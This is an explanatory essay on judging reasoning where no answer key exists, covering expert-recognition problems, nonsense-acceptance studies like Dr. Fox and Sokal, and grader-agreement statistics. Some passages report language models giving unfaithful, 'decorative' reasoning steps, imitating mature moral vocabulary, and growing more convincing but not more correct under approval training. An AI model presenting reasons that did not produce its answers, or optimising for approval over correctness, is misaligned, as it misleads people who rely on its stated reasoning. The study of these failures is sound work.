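# Telling genuine from performed reasoning where there is no answer key

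## What can "good reasoning" mean where there is no answer key?

Teachers, journal referees and judges all grade reasoning when they decide how well someone's reasons support a conclusion. This is easiest when they can check a response against ground truth, an answer known independently of the graders, as with an algebra exercise. Questions such as whether animals have rights or why an empire collapsed have no ground truth, or have it only in part, so graders must judge the reasoning itself. They may then mistake the style of good argument for the ability to reason well. The same worry now applies to large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, which can write in the style of good argument on almost any subject.

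### When the answer comes, if it comes

Many policy judgments can be checked only later. If an analyst says in March that a ceasefire will last the year, anyone can see in January whether it did. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, makes the point with an eclipse. Few people today can say whether there will be one over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell.

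History is a mixed case because only some of its questions have recoverable answers. A letter in an archive can settle when a minister received a warning, but not whether the war would still have happened under a different minister.

Most questions in philosophy are never settled. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. One of the paper's examples is whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. Many subjects mix conceptual questions with other kinds. For example, which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question, while whether a given list of those properties is self-contradictory is a mathematical one.

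A question can stay open for a long time without being conceptual. Cooper and colleagues classed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as non-conceptual when it was still unsolved but mathematicians already agreed on what would settle it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved it in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had passed it. Ethics has no comparable tool for checking each step of an argument.

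### Truth, soundness, persuasion and fluency

Without an answer key, graders easily confuse four properties of an answer. Its conclusion may be true. Its reasoning may be sound, which here means that the reasons support the conclusion and survive relevant objections. Its text may be persuasive, meaning that it convinces readers, and fluent, meaning that it reads smoothly and sounds like writing from the field.

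Cooper and colleagues give an example of a correct verdict reached on bad grounds. A short text claims to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two critics conclude that the derivation fails. The first objects that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". The second objects to the premise that all her beliefs are true, since anyone who accepts it endorses her moral beliefs along with the rest. Only the second objection works, because a report of what somebody believes is a plain fact, whatever the belief is about. On a scale from 0 to 1, three expert raters gave the second objection between 0.95 and 1 overall and the first between 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, assessed the first objection under tidy headings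 and gave it 0.9 for strength.

A grader who looks only at verdicts would give the two critics the same mark. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on AI and ethics and found that evaluations mostly check whether a model's verdicts match human ones.

Sound reasoning can also end in a false conclusion. If one illness causes a set of symptoms in nineteen patients out of twenty, a doctor who diagnoses it has reasoned well even about the twentieth patient, who has something else. Sound reasoning doesn't have to be fluent either. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to put the Riemann proof into ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

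Persuasiveness is an argument's effect on its audience, and many people find horoscopes persuasive. It also differs from fluency, since a halting eyewitness may convince a jury when a polished press release would not. Scientific American describes an experiment in which 900 people recruited online favoured moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, over advice from the philosopher and columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah. Their preference shows how the advice struck them, but not whether it was better.

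*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) uses three conditions from the logician Trudy Govier that a grader can apply without knowing the right answer. The premises must be reasonable to believe, they must be relevant to the conclusion, and together they must give enough reason to accept it. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because irrelevant premises can never be enough, and believable, relevant ones may still give too little support. A utilitarian and a believer in absolute duties can reach opposite verdicts and both pass. The first condition is the weak one, because a grader who finds a premise absurd will mark the argument down, and disagreement about the conclusion can affect the grade that way.

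### Two senses of performed reasoning

Performed reasoning is output that has the outward marks of good reasoning but was produced without the skill or the process that those marks normally indicate. Lacking the skill and not following the process are separate faults.

One way to perform reasoning is to imitate the features of good reasoning. For example, a student might notice that good essays contain the phrase "one might object" and write it in front of an objection that nobody would make. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with maths, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would not thereby be competent, since it would have to reproduce their mistakes. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses the term "moral ventriloquism" for something similar in 13 language models. Regardless of their size or how they were prompted, the models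 overwhelmingly used the language that developmental psychologists associate with the most mature moral thinkers. This evidence is correlational, and it relies on a standard based on human development. A model could in principle have acquired the skill without going through the human stages.

The other fault is unfaithfulness, which means that the stated reasons did not produce the conclusion. For example, a manager might hire someone out of friendship and then cite that person's qualifications. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) calls a language model's reasoning steps "decorative" if researchers can remove them without changing the answer.

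Imitation and unfaithfulness can each occur without the other. A barrister's closing speech may be an excellent argument and have nothing to do with what the barrister privately thinks, while a child who says "because I want it" faithfully reports a poor reason. A grader who has only the finished text can hope to catch imitation, but unfaithfulness may leave no trace in the text.

One working test for imitated quality is to change the substance of a case while keeping its surface familiar. In the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. The test could keep this wording but replace the five people with shop mannequins. Anyone who still weighs five lives against one is reciting rather than thinking about the case. The reverse test changes the wording but keeps the substance, in which case the verdict should stay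 the same. In the conference version of their paper, Kilov and colleagues mention a 2022 result in which rewording that kept the moral content flipped models' verdicts.

Their own experiments support this. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that models did better than lay people on standard moral vignettes, but several did worse on new cases where the relevant features were buried among irrelevant ones. Those models were from 2025, and *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that such findings have been overstated. When frontier models were asked to write rubrics for moral cases (written lists of what graders should look for), they included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations that people had put in theirs. This is good evidence that the models can identify what matters in a case, but weaker evidence that they weigh those things well, since a list of considerations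 does not show how much each one counts. Passing an altered case is also only useful evidence if the alteration was new to the test-taker, so the mannequins will work only once or twice.

### Reliability and validity

Grading is reliable to the extent that repeated or independent gradings of the same work agree, and valid to the extent that the grades measure the quality they are meant to measure. It can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that shows 74 kilograms three mornings in a row for someone who weighs 70.

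The owner of a scale can find a fault by putting a known weight on it. Graders of philosophy have no such check, so researchers tend to report what they can compute, which is agreement. Henselmans and colleagues used two language models as judges and found that they agreed 89.6 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed. That is respectable reliability, but it does not show that the defences they failed were the bad ones. Both judges were also among the nine models being tested. Two graders who share a weakness for confident prose will agree closely. Low agreement would be informative, though, because if graders' verdicts vary widely, most of the graders must be measuring something other than the quality of the reasoning.

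### The novice's problem

One reply is to leave the grading to experts, but then somebody has to pick the experts. Plato already has Socrates ask, in the *Charmides*, whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman gives the problem its modern form. Two apparent experts disagree, and a novice, who has no opinion in the field worth relying on, must decide which of them to trust. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

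- the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who assess experts, including formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' past track records

Novices find it hard to judge the arguments directly because they can't check many of the premises. Goldman suggests watching the exchange instead. If one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never rebuts any in return, the novice has some sign of who knows more. Goldman grants that quick, smooth replies are a doubtful sign of expertise, since coached witnesses give them too. Levy (2024) is more critical, arguing in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a layperson can only tell whether a rebuttal sounds convincing, and that a well-prepared debater will sound more convincing than a real expert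 unless the expert can also debate.

Agreement from other experts looks stronger, and Goldman shows with a little probability theory when it is worth nothing. Let expert X believe some hypothesis H. How far this should move the novice depends on a ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies by another ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

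Suppose an expert, X, would believe a hypothesis, H, with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so a novice who started at even odds should be 80 per cent confident in H after learning that X believes it. If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X thinks, Y's ratio is 1 once the novice knows X's view, and the novice should stay at 80 per cent however many such disciples agree. If Y is just as good as X and judged independently, Y's ratio is also 4, and the novice's confidence should rise to about 94 per cent. So the novice can learn little from the number of people who agree without knowing how they came to agree. Levy doubts that outsiders can find this out, because scientists constantly rely on one another for good reason, and judging when they do so too much takes knowledge of the particular field.

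On Goldman's account, credentials are another form of agreement, because examiners certify trainees who have mastered the examiners' own methods and basic beliefs. Bias is often easier for an outsider to spot. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of studies with drug-company sponsors. But a novice who compares two members of a discipline will not detect a bias that the whole discipline shares.

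Goldman thinks the track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. A novice can see that someone who keeps predicting eclipses correctly has some expertise, without knowing how the predictions work. Track records suit fields where the answer becomes known later. Philosophy never produces such a record, so the novice is left with the other four sources. Levy accepts that people use all these criteria sensibly, but only to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will extend that misplaced trust to new sources.

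### Cognitive islands

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes the domains where this difficulty is worst. A cognitive island is a domain in which only an expert can recognise another expert. It must be subtle, so that no test of expertise gives a result outsiders can judge. Axe-throwing is not subtle, because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. A cognitive island must also be isolated, with no connection to another field that has such a test. Particle physics is subtle but not isolated. Laypeople cannot judge the physicists, but they can see that reactors run, and the engineers who build reactors rely on the physics. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands, with philosophy a possible third. Isolation comes in degrees, and high finance may have been nearly an island for a while before the mortgage crash.

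The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral advice is useless because only people without moral expertise need it, and they cannot recognise who has it. Nguyen replies that this treats expertise as all or nothing, when most people who want advice are partial experts. In one of Nguyen's cases, the narrator has a friend who reaches in moments the moral verdicts that would take the narrator a month. The narrator defers to her when a plagiarism case needs a decision that day.

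Nguyen argues that I can use my own judgment to find advisers who are better than me, if I look at how we came to agree. If I only counted how often we agreed, I could perhaps find equals but never anyone better. Suppose an academic adviser keeps raising arguments against my settled views, and on reflection I keep giving way. Or suppose a friend shares my intuitions but explains them far better than I can. In both cases, my own judgment alone gives me reason to rank the other person above myself. If that is right, a competent grader can recognise an argument better than any the grader could have written.

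Nguyen does not think anyone can supply a public licence on an island, meaning a way of certifying experts that all sides accept. People with different moral views will choose different experts, or rank the same ones differently, so they cannot ask a common panel to settle their disagreement.

The same dependence on one's own judgment can lead to what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. People use experts to check their beliefs, but they choose those experts using the same beliefs, so they have no independent way to discover a mistake. Those who start out roughly right improve, while a racist picks more fanatical racists as advisers and gets worse. This can happen without laziness or bad faith, through ordinary checking that starts from bad beliefs. Trusting everyone equally doesn't easily solve the problem. In computer models by Bert Baumgaertner that Nguyen discusses, it helped only on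 the assumption that confident people are more often correct. Without that assumption, it spread whichever beliefs were already most deeply entrenched.

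## How easily does fluent imitation pass for good reasoning?

Demonstrations that people accept fluent nonsense go back at least to the 1970s. They usually measure whether people enjoyed, published or agreed with something, all of which people can do without judging that the reasons given support the conclusion.

### A lecture with nothing in it

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly reported on a lecture called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The lecturer, "Dr. Fox", was an actor who knew nothing about the subject. According to Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, he had an impressive invented biography and filled an hour's lecture and a half-hour discussion with contradictions, meaningless words and irrelevant jokes. The three audiences totalled 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists and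 social workers. They rated the lecture as clear and stimulating, and none of them realised it was nonsense. Nine said they had read Dr. Fox's publications, according to Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*.

The researchers concluded that satisfied students may have only an illusion of having learned. Their design could not show this because they had no control group and neither tested the listeners nor asked them how much they had learned. Ware himself pointed out the missing measure of learning a year later, when he and Williams tried to supply one in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974). They filmed the same actor giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, three with humour and enthusiasm and three without. The lectures contained 26, 14 or 4 points of substance. Each of 207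 students watched one lecture, rated it, and took a 26-question test.

| Delivery | Points of substance | Mean rating | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was lively, ratings did not differ significantly between a full lecture and a nearly empty one, though students who saw the nearly empty one scored lower on the test. When the delivery was flat, students rated the fullest of the three lectures well above the other two. So lively delivery hid how little a lecture contained. But it also raised test scores. Students who saw a lively lecture covering 4 points did as well on the test as those who saw a flat one covering 26. Ware and Williams could not tell whether a lively lecturer had taught students more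 or had only made them try harder on the test.

Four decades later, Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several samples of students. The students liked it too, even when the researchers removed the introduction that called Dr. Fox a world expert, reversed the wording of the questions, or warned them that people tend to agree with questionnaire statements. A class that had studied game theory also gave favourable ratings. But when the researchers asked the students whether they had learned anything, almost all said no. They had enjoyed the lecture but had not been fooled by it. A grading form should therefore ask directly about the quality that matters, because people may rate a speaker generously but still answer honestly when asked about the content.

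Style can affect grades in print as well. Armstrong rewrote the concluding sections of four management papers to make them easier to read, while trying to keep the content the same. He then asked 32 management academics, most of whom had refereed for journals, to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7. They gave the easy versions lower marks. For one paper, the easy version averaged 2.9 and the original 4.6. Armstrong also made harder versions of two of the passages, and these scored slightly below the originals. The study was small, and the easy versions were much easier than anything in a real management journal, so readers may have marked them down for not sounding like research. That would still be a mistake, since the research was the same. Fluent academic prose usually reads smoothly and sounds like the field, but the study also shows that these two qualities can have opposite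 effects on a grade.

### Sokal's hoax

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a parody in *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies. It declared physical reality a social and linguistic construct and found traces of nineteenth-century liberalism in the axiom of equality, which is only the rule in set theory that two sets with the same members are the same set. In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal explained that he had wanted to see whether a leading journal would publish nonsense if it sounded good and flattered the editors' views. He admitted that the experiment was uncontrolled.

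*Social Text* did not use outside referees, so the parody went only to its editors. One of them, Andrew Ross, gave their side in a message later forwarded to a mailing list (Windward, 1996, *Re: Sokal article*). He wrote that they found the article "a little hokey" and would have rejected it from a humanist, but took it for a physicist's earnest attempt to find support in postmodern philosophy. They asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophy and most of the footnotes, he resisted, and they set the article aside until they needed contributions to a special issue on the "Science Wars". Ross wrote that they had not read it as something "whose scholarly worth had to be judged".

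The editors had an obvious motive to say afterwards that they had never thought much of the paper. But if Ross's account is accurate, the hoax showed that they would skip the assessment for an author whose credentials were useful to them. It did not test whether they could recognise bad reasoning.

The literary theorist Stanley Fish complained that scholarship depends on trust, and that Sokal had abused it. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel answered in a letter printed in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996). They wrote that a referee has to trust the report of an experiment, but that Sokal had submitted an interpretation of physics whose whole argument was on the page. The editors could have judged whether it was cogent without knowing whether he meant it. The same is true of most philosophy, where a referee can inspect the whole argument.

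In the same collection of letters, the sociologist Steve Fuller, who had written for the special issue, admitted that he had not detected the hoax at first. But the article hadn't impressed him. He thought its author was a physicist who fell back on postmodern jargon because he knew too little about the history of his own field. Fuller was wrong about the author's sincerity, but he had noticed that something was wrong with the work.

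In *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove* (1998), Sokal later conceded that the publication of his parody proved only that the editors of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty, not that the whole field was nonsense or even that its standards were generally lax.

A later hoax did face peer review. Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian spent a year writing 20 parodies of work in gender studies and related fields, and the *Washington Examiner* reports that journals had accepted seven of them when the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the project. Their hoax is better evidence about referees than Sokal's single case. But they sent no comparable parodies to other disciplines, so it cannot show that these fields are unusually easy to fool. They also did not insert known faults into sound papers, as some studies of peer review have done.

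### Profound sentences and irrelevant brains

Laboratory studies can use much shorter texts, which makes it easier to vary one thing at a time. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, took ten sentences from websites that string impressive words together at random. One was "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". In their first study, 280 Canadian undergraduates rated how profound each sentence was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. Students who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer tended to give lower ratings, with a moderate correlation of −0.33.

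The instructions, however, encouraged charitable readings. Students were told that the researchers were interested in how people experience the profound, and were asked to think about what each sentence might mean. Four of the five possible answers granted the sentence some profundity. Students who found a private meaning in a random sentence were reading it roughly as people read a line of poetry. The study is good evidence that people credit vague language with depth, but because none of the sentences gave a reason for anything, it is only indirect evidence about how people would grade an argument.

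Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) came closer to testing arguments in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. They wrote short explanations of 18 psychological findings, some good and others that merely restated the finding. They added an irrelevant remark about the brain to half of each kind, for example that scans show activity in a region already known to be involved in the task. People then rated how satisfying the explanations were. The 81 novices preferred good explanations to bad ones, but the irrelevant neuroscience made the bad ones considerably more satisfying to them. It had a similar effect on 22 students taking a neuroscience course. It did not raise the ratings of the 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower when it was added.

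Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) replicated the effect on non-experts in *Superfluous neuroscience information makes explanations of psychological phenomena more appealing*, and found that pictures of brains didn't strengthen it. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) argued in *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* that the effect extends beyond neuroscience. People also preferred explanations in other sciences when these included irrelevant information from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological.

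On average, novices in the original study could tell good explanations from bad, but they could not discount irrelevant material from a field they did not know. The experts could, but the material came from their own field. A moral philosopher grading an essay full of irrelevant game theory might do no better than the novices.

### An essay written for a machine

Computer programs can also give high scores to fluent essays that make no real argument. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. From up to three keywords, it produced a meaningless essay of grammatical sentences and rare words. Perelman submitted one about privacy to a commercial essay-scoring program, which gave it 5.4 out of 6.

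Programs of that generation counted features such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure, because these correlate with human graders' marks in ordinary student essays. The programs could agree well with human graders as long as nobody tailored their writing to the program. BABEL produced the features without the thought that usually comes with them, so the correlation broke down. The demonstration did not show that ordinary students' scores were badly wrong, or that BABEL could have fooled a person for more than a sentence or two. It is also little evidence about today's LLM judges (language models used as graders), which work quite differently. But the weakness it exploited is general, because a sign of quality is less informative once someone aims at the sign itself. Training language models on human approval can likewise make them more convincing without making them more correct.

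### Telling a machine from a person

With language models, experimenters have mostly tested whether readers can tell machine text from human text, which is a different task from spotting bad reasoning. If readers cannot tell which of two essays a machine wrote, they may be poor graders, the machine may have copied the surface features of good work, or its reasoning may really be as good as the human's. The failure alone does not show which explanation is right. Success is just as hard to interpret, because a reader can recognise machine text by its punctuation without learning anything about its arguments.

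The best-known test in philosophy involved Daniel Dennett, who was famous for his work on consciousness. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, took GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, and trained it further on Dennett's writings. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without selecting the best. Readers then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing and the 80 per cent or so that the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Members of the public, who only had to say which answer came from a human philosopher, did hardly better than chance.

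*Publishing Robots* (Eva, Hadsell and Huitt) cites this experiment as a sign that AI can already passably emulate analytic philosophers. The experiment supports that claim for short answers in Dennett's manner. But the experts were judging what sounded like Dennett, so a poor argument in his favourite vocabulary could do better than a brilliant argument against his views. Short answers also leave little room for the faults that appear when a writer has to sustain an argument for twenty pages.

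A study at the University of Reading comes closer to measuring quality, because the examiners were marking as usual, unaware of the experiment. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted 33 scripts written by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to unsupervised exams in five undergraduate psychology modules. Markers raised no concerns about 94 per cent of them. On average, the AI scripts scored about half a grade boundary higher than those of real students. The students did better in only one module, from the final year, and the researchers thought this might be because it required more abstract reasoning.

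The high marks may well have been fair. Much of undergraduate psychology has answers a marker can check, and a script that describes an experiment correctly deserves credit whoever wrote it. The study also could not rule out that some of the real students had used AI. It is therefore strong evidence that markers do not notice AI text when they aren't looking for it, but only weak evidence that they reward empty reasoning.

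In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked participants to read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and some by language models, and to guess the source of each and say whether they agreed with it. Participants guessed the source better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. Overall, they did not prefer the human justifications, and in particularly hard moral cases they favoured the language models'. But they agreed less with a justification when they believed it came from an AI, whether or not it did.

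The researchers call this an anti-AI bias. People may also attribute to a machine whatever they already dislike, which could explain part of the pattern. Participants tended to reject justifications that weighed costs against benefits, possibly because they expected an AI to argue that way. Either way, a reader's guess about the author and their opinion of the argument are related. Some of the cues that affected both, such as length and typing errors, have nothing to do with whether an argument works. This is a practical reason to ask graders to mark the reasoning before they guess who wrote it.

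### AI text in philosophy journals

By late 2026 the question had extended from experiments to published philosophy. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 11,954 papers published from 2021 to 2026, drawn from two respected journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and two large archives. He set the detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1 per cent of papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. The share of papers flagged rose from that 1 per cent to around 12 per cent in 2026.

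That figure covers any text that seems to have gone through an AI model. A paper that a philosopher wrote in Portuguese and translated with AI would count, and so might one whose English a model had polished. Weinberg (2026) introduces the work in *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* and repeats Noichl's caution that the estimate depends on the choice of detector and threshold. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the kind of error Noichl calibrated for would explain only a small part of the 12 per cent. The estimate doesn't measure the quality of the papers.

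Editors who suspect that submissions are AI-written mostly describe bad papers. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, from July 2026, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote that only one of about a dozen suspected papers had seemed promising enough to send to a referee. Others introduced formalism they never used, or announced arguments they never gave. Daniel Greco, who has seen such papers as an editor and as a referee, described pages that say very little. Graham Harman had just reviewed an article in which at least half the sentences were essentially lists of terms.

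These complaints describe imitation. Good papers in formal philosophy often contain definitions and symbols because the argument needs them, but these papers contained symbols that no argument used. A referee can check whether a definition or section is only there for show by asking if removing it would change anything, which doesn't require guessing who the author was. Human authors sometimes fail this check too.

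The editors' reports are skewed as evidence about AI papers in general, though. A weak paper attracts suspicion, and a good paper that a model largely wrote may attract none, so editors who rely on their suspicions will tend to find that AI papers are weak. Easwaran believes that nothing truly written by AI gets past an editor's initial screening. The editors' experience cannot establish this, and Noichl's estimate does not refute it, since the papers it counts may be largely human work that was polished or translated. Referees and editors also sometimes disagree about whether a paper is AI-written. The same Daily Nous post quotes a referee who was "completely convinced" after 20 minutes that a submission was mostly AI, but whose editor did not share that confidence.

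In at least one case, everybody knew that AI had mostly written a published article. The journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* deliberately published the article, by Simon Goldstein, in August 2026. According to Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, the journal wanted to start a debate, and after many responses it placed strict limits on AI in the articles it publishes. One of its associate editors said that journals exist both to spread new knowledge and to identify talented researchers.

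Authorship matters much more for identifying talent than for spreading knowledge. Eva and colleagues give the example of Bob, who writes excellent papers in his sleep but is a terrible philosopher when awake. They think a journal should publish his papers, because its main job is to spread excellent work, and leave hiring committees to assess his ability. A committee that interviewed him would soon learn that his papers are a poor guide to how well he reasons in conversation. A referee with only the papers could not discover this, but would not need to know it to judge their arguments.

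## Do experts agree on which reasoning is good?

When there is no answer key for a piece of reasoning, institutions often ask more than one expert to read it. Universities mark some essays twice, and journals send a paper to two or three referees. If experts who read separately reach the same verdict, they are probably responding to the work and not just to their own moods. In studies of exam marking, peer review and intelligence analysis, experts have usually agreed more than chance would predict, but often not much more.

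### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two graders each read the same 100 essays and pass 80 of them:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| First grader fails | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 76 essays, which sounds respectable. But two graders who each passed 80 essays at random, without reading any, would on average both pass 64 (0.8 × 0.8 of the 100) and both fail 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far the graders get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

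kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value here reflects real disagreement, since the second grader passes 12 of the 20 essays that the first grader fails.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, so it is hard to interpret without the pass rate. If each grader had passed only 50 essays and they still agreed on 76, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.52. Some researchers think kappa understates how well graders agree. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, an analysis of refereeing at a German journal, recommends other statistics and reports that referees there agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection.

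For numerical marks, researchers often use an intraclass correlation instead, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the pieces of work. The rest comes from differences between graders and from chance.

### Essays and exam scripts

For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) gave 300 papers by American college freshmen to 53 distinguished readers, who included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. The readers could choose from nine grades. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94 per cent received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31.

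The researchers had let the readers apply their own standards because they wanted to find out what people disagreed about. They then looked for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together, and found five "schools of thought", which gave different weight to ideas, form, personal flavour, mechanics and wording. The readers also agreed to a substantial extent about which papers were good, but more than half the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader.

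Exam boards try to reduce such differences with mark schemes, training and monitoring. In England they slip answers that senior examiners have already marked into each examiner's pile and compare the two marks. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, used about 16.4 million of these and similar comparisons, mostly from summer 2017, to estimate how likely a candidate was to get the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have given. The probability was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Ofqual, the exams regulator, put the averages for history, English language and English literature at around 0.55 to 0.6 in *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019). But in every qualification, candidates had a better than 95 per cent chance of getting the senior examiners' grade or one next to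 it.

Sherwood, in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, concludes from these figures that about a quarter of all grades are wrong. Ofqual replies that a single answer can have several legitimate marks. If an essay falls between "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge", one examiner may give it 7 and another 8 without either making a mistake. Sherwood accepts this, but objects that a candidate's future still depends on who happened to mark the script. That is a fair complaint about the exams, but it does not show that examiners cannot recognise good work, since a difference of one mark is enough to change the grade of a script near a boundary. The figures also measure agreement with senior examiners, who may be wrong.

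In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues asked experienced examiners to discuss answers that had received a spread of marks. Examiners had disagreed on 46 of the 56 English language answers at least partly because the mark scheme did not define quality precisely enough. Many were strong in one respect and weak in another, and the scheme did not specify how to balance the two. In 35 cases, the examiners had drawn different inferences from the writing itself, for example because only some noticed a subtle point.

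Some examiners also described shortcuts. One said that an answer covering two and a half sides, in paragraphs and readable handwriting, often gets 5 out of 8, and that examiners can see this without reading a word. Examiners also guessed whether a candidate was a boy or a native speaker. The researchers had chosen unusually difficult answers, so these habits may be less common in ordinary marking. But if most examiners took the same shortcut, their marks would agree more.

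Biology examiners also argued openly in meetings with the principal examiner, who sets the standard for a paper, while English examiners tended to defer and were often reluctant to admit having given a mark far from the principal examiner's. A panel that agrees by deferring only repeats one person's opinion, like the disciples in Goldman's example. Graders' marks are therefore useful as separate evidence only if someone records them before the discussion.

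### Referees and committees

Academic referees are specialists, and they have more time than exam markers. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of agreement between referees, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17, and the average intraclass correlation was 0.34. Even these values may be too high, because small studies reported more agreement than large ones, which suggests that small studies finding little agreement tend to go unpublished.

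Referees do not seem to agree more in subjects where more of the claims can be checked. Bornmann and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between the natural sciences, the medical sciences, the social sciences, and economics and law, though they had no separate category for the humanities. For grant applications, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites reliabilities for a single reviewer of 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 in the sciences. This is probably because referees in every field spend much of their effort judging whether a project is important or original, and those questions have no answer key even in physics. Choosing reviewers differently does not seem to help much either. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found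 that most of the factors they tested, which included reviewers' experience and expertise, had only small effects on agreement.

Conferences allow a cleaner test, because organisers can send the same paper to two separate committees. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did this with about a tenth of its submissions in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had grown more than fivefold, and the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. In both years, a different set of reviewers would have rejected about half the accepted papers.

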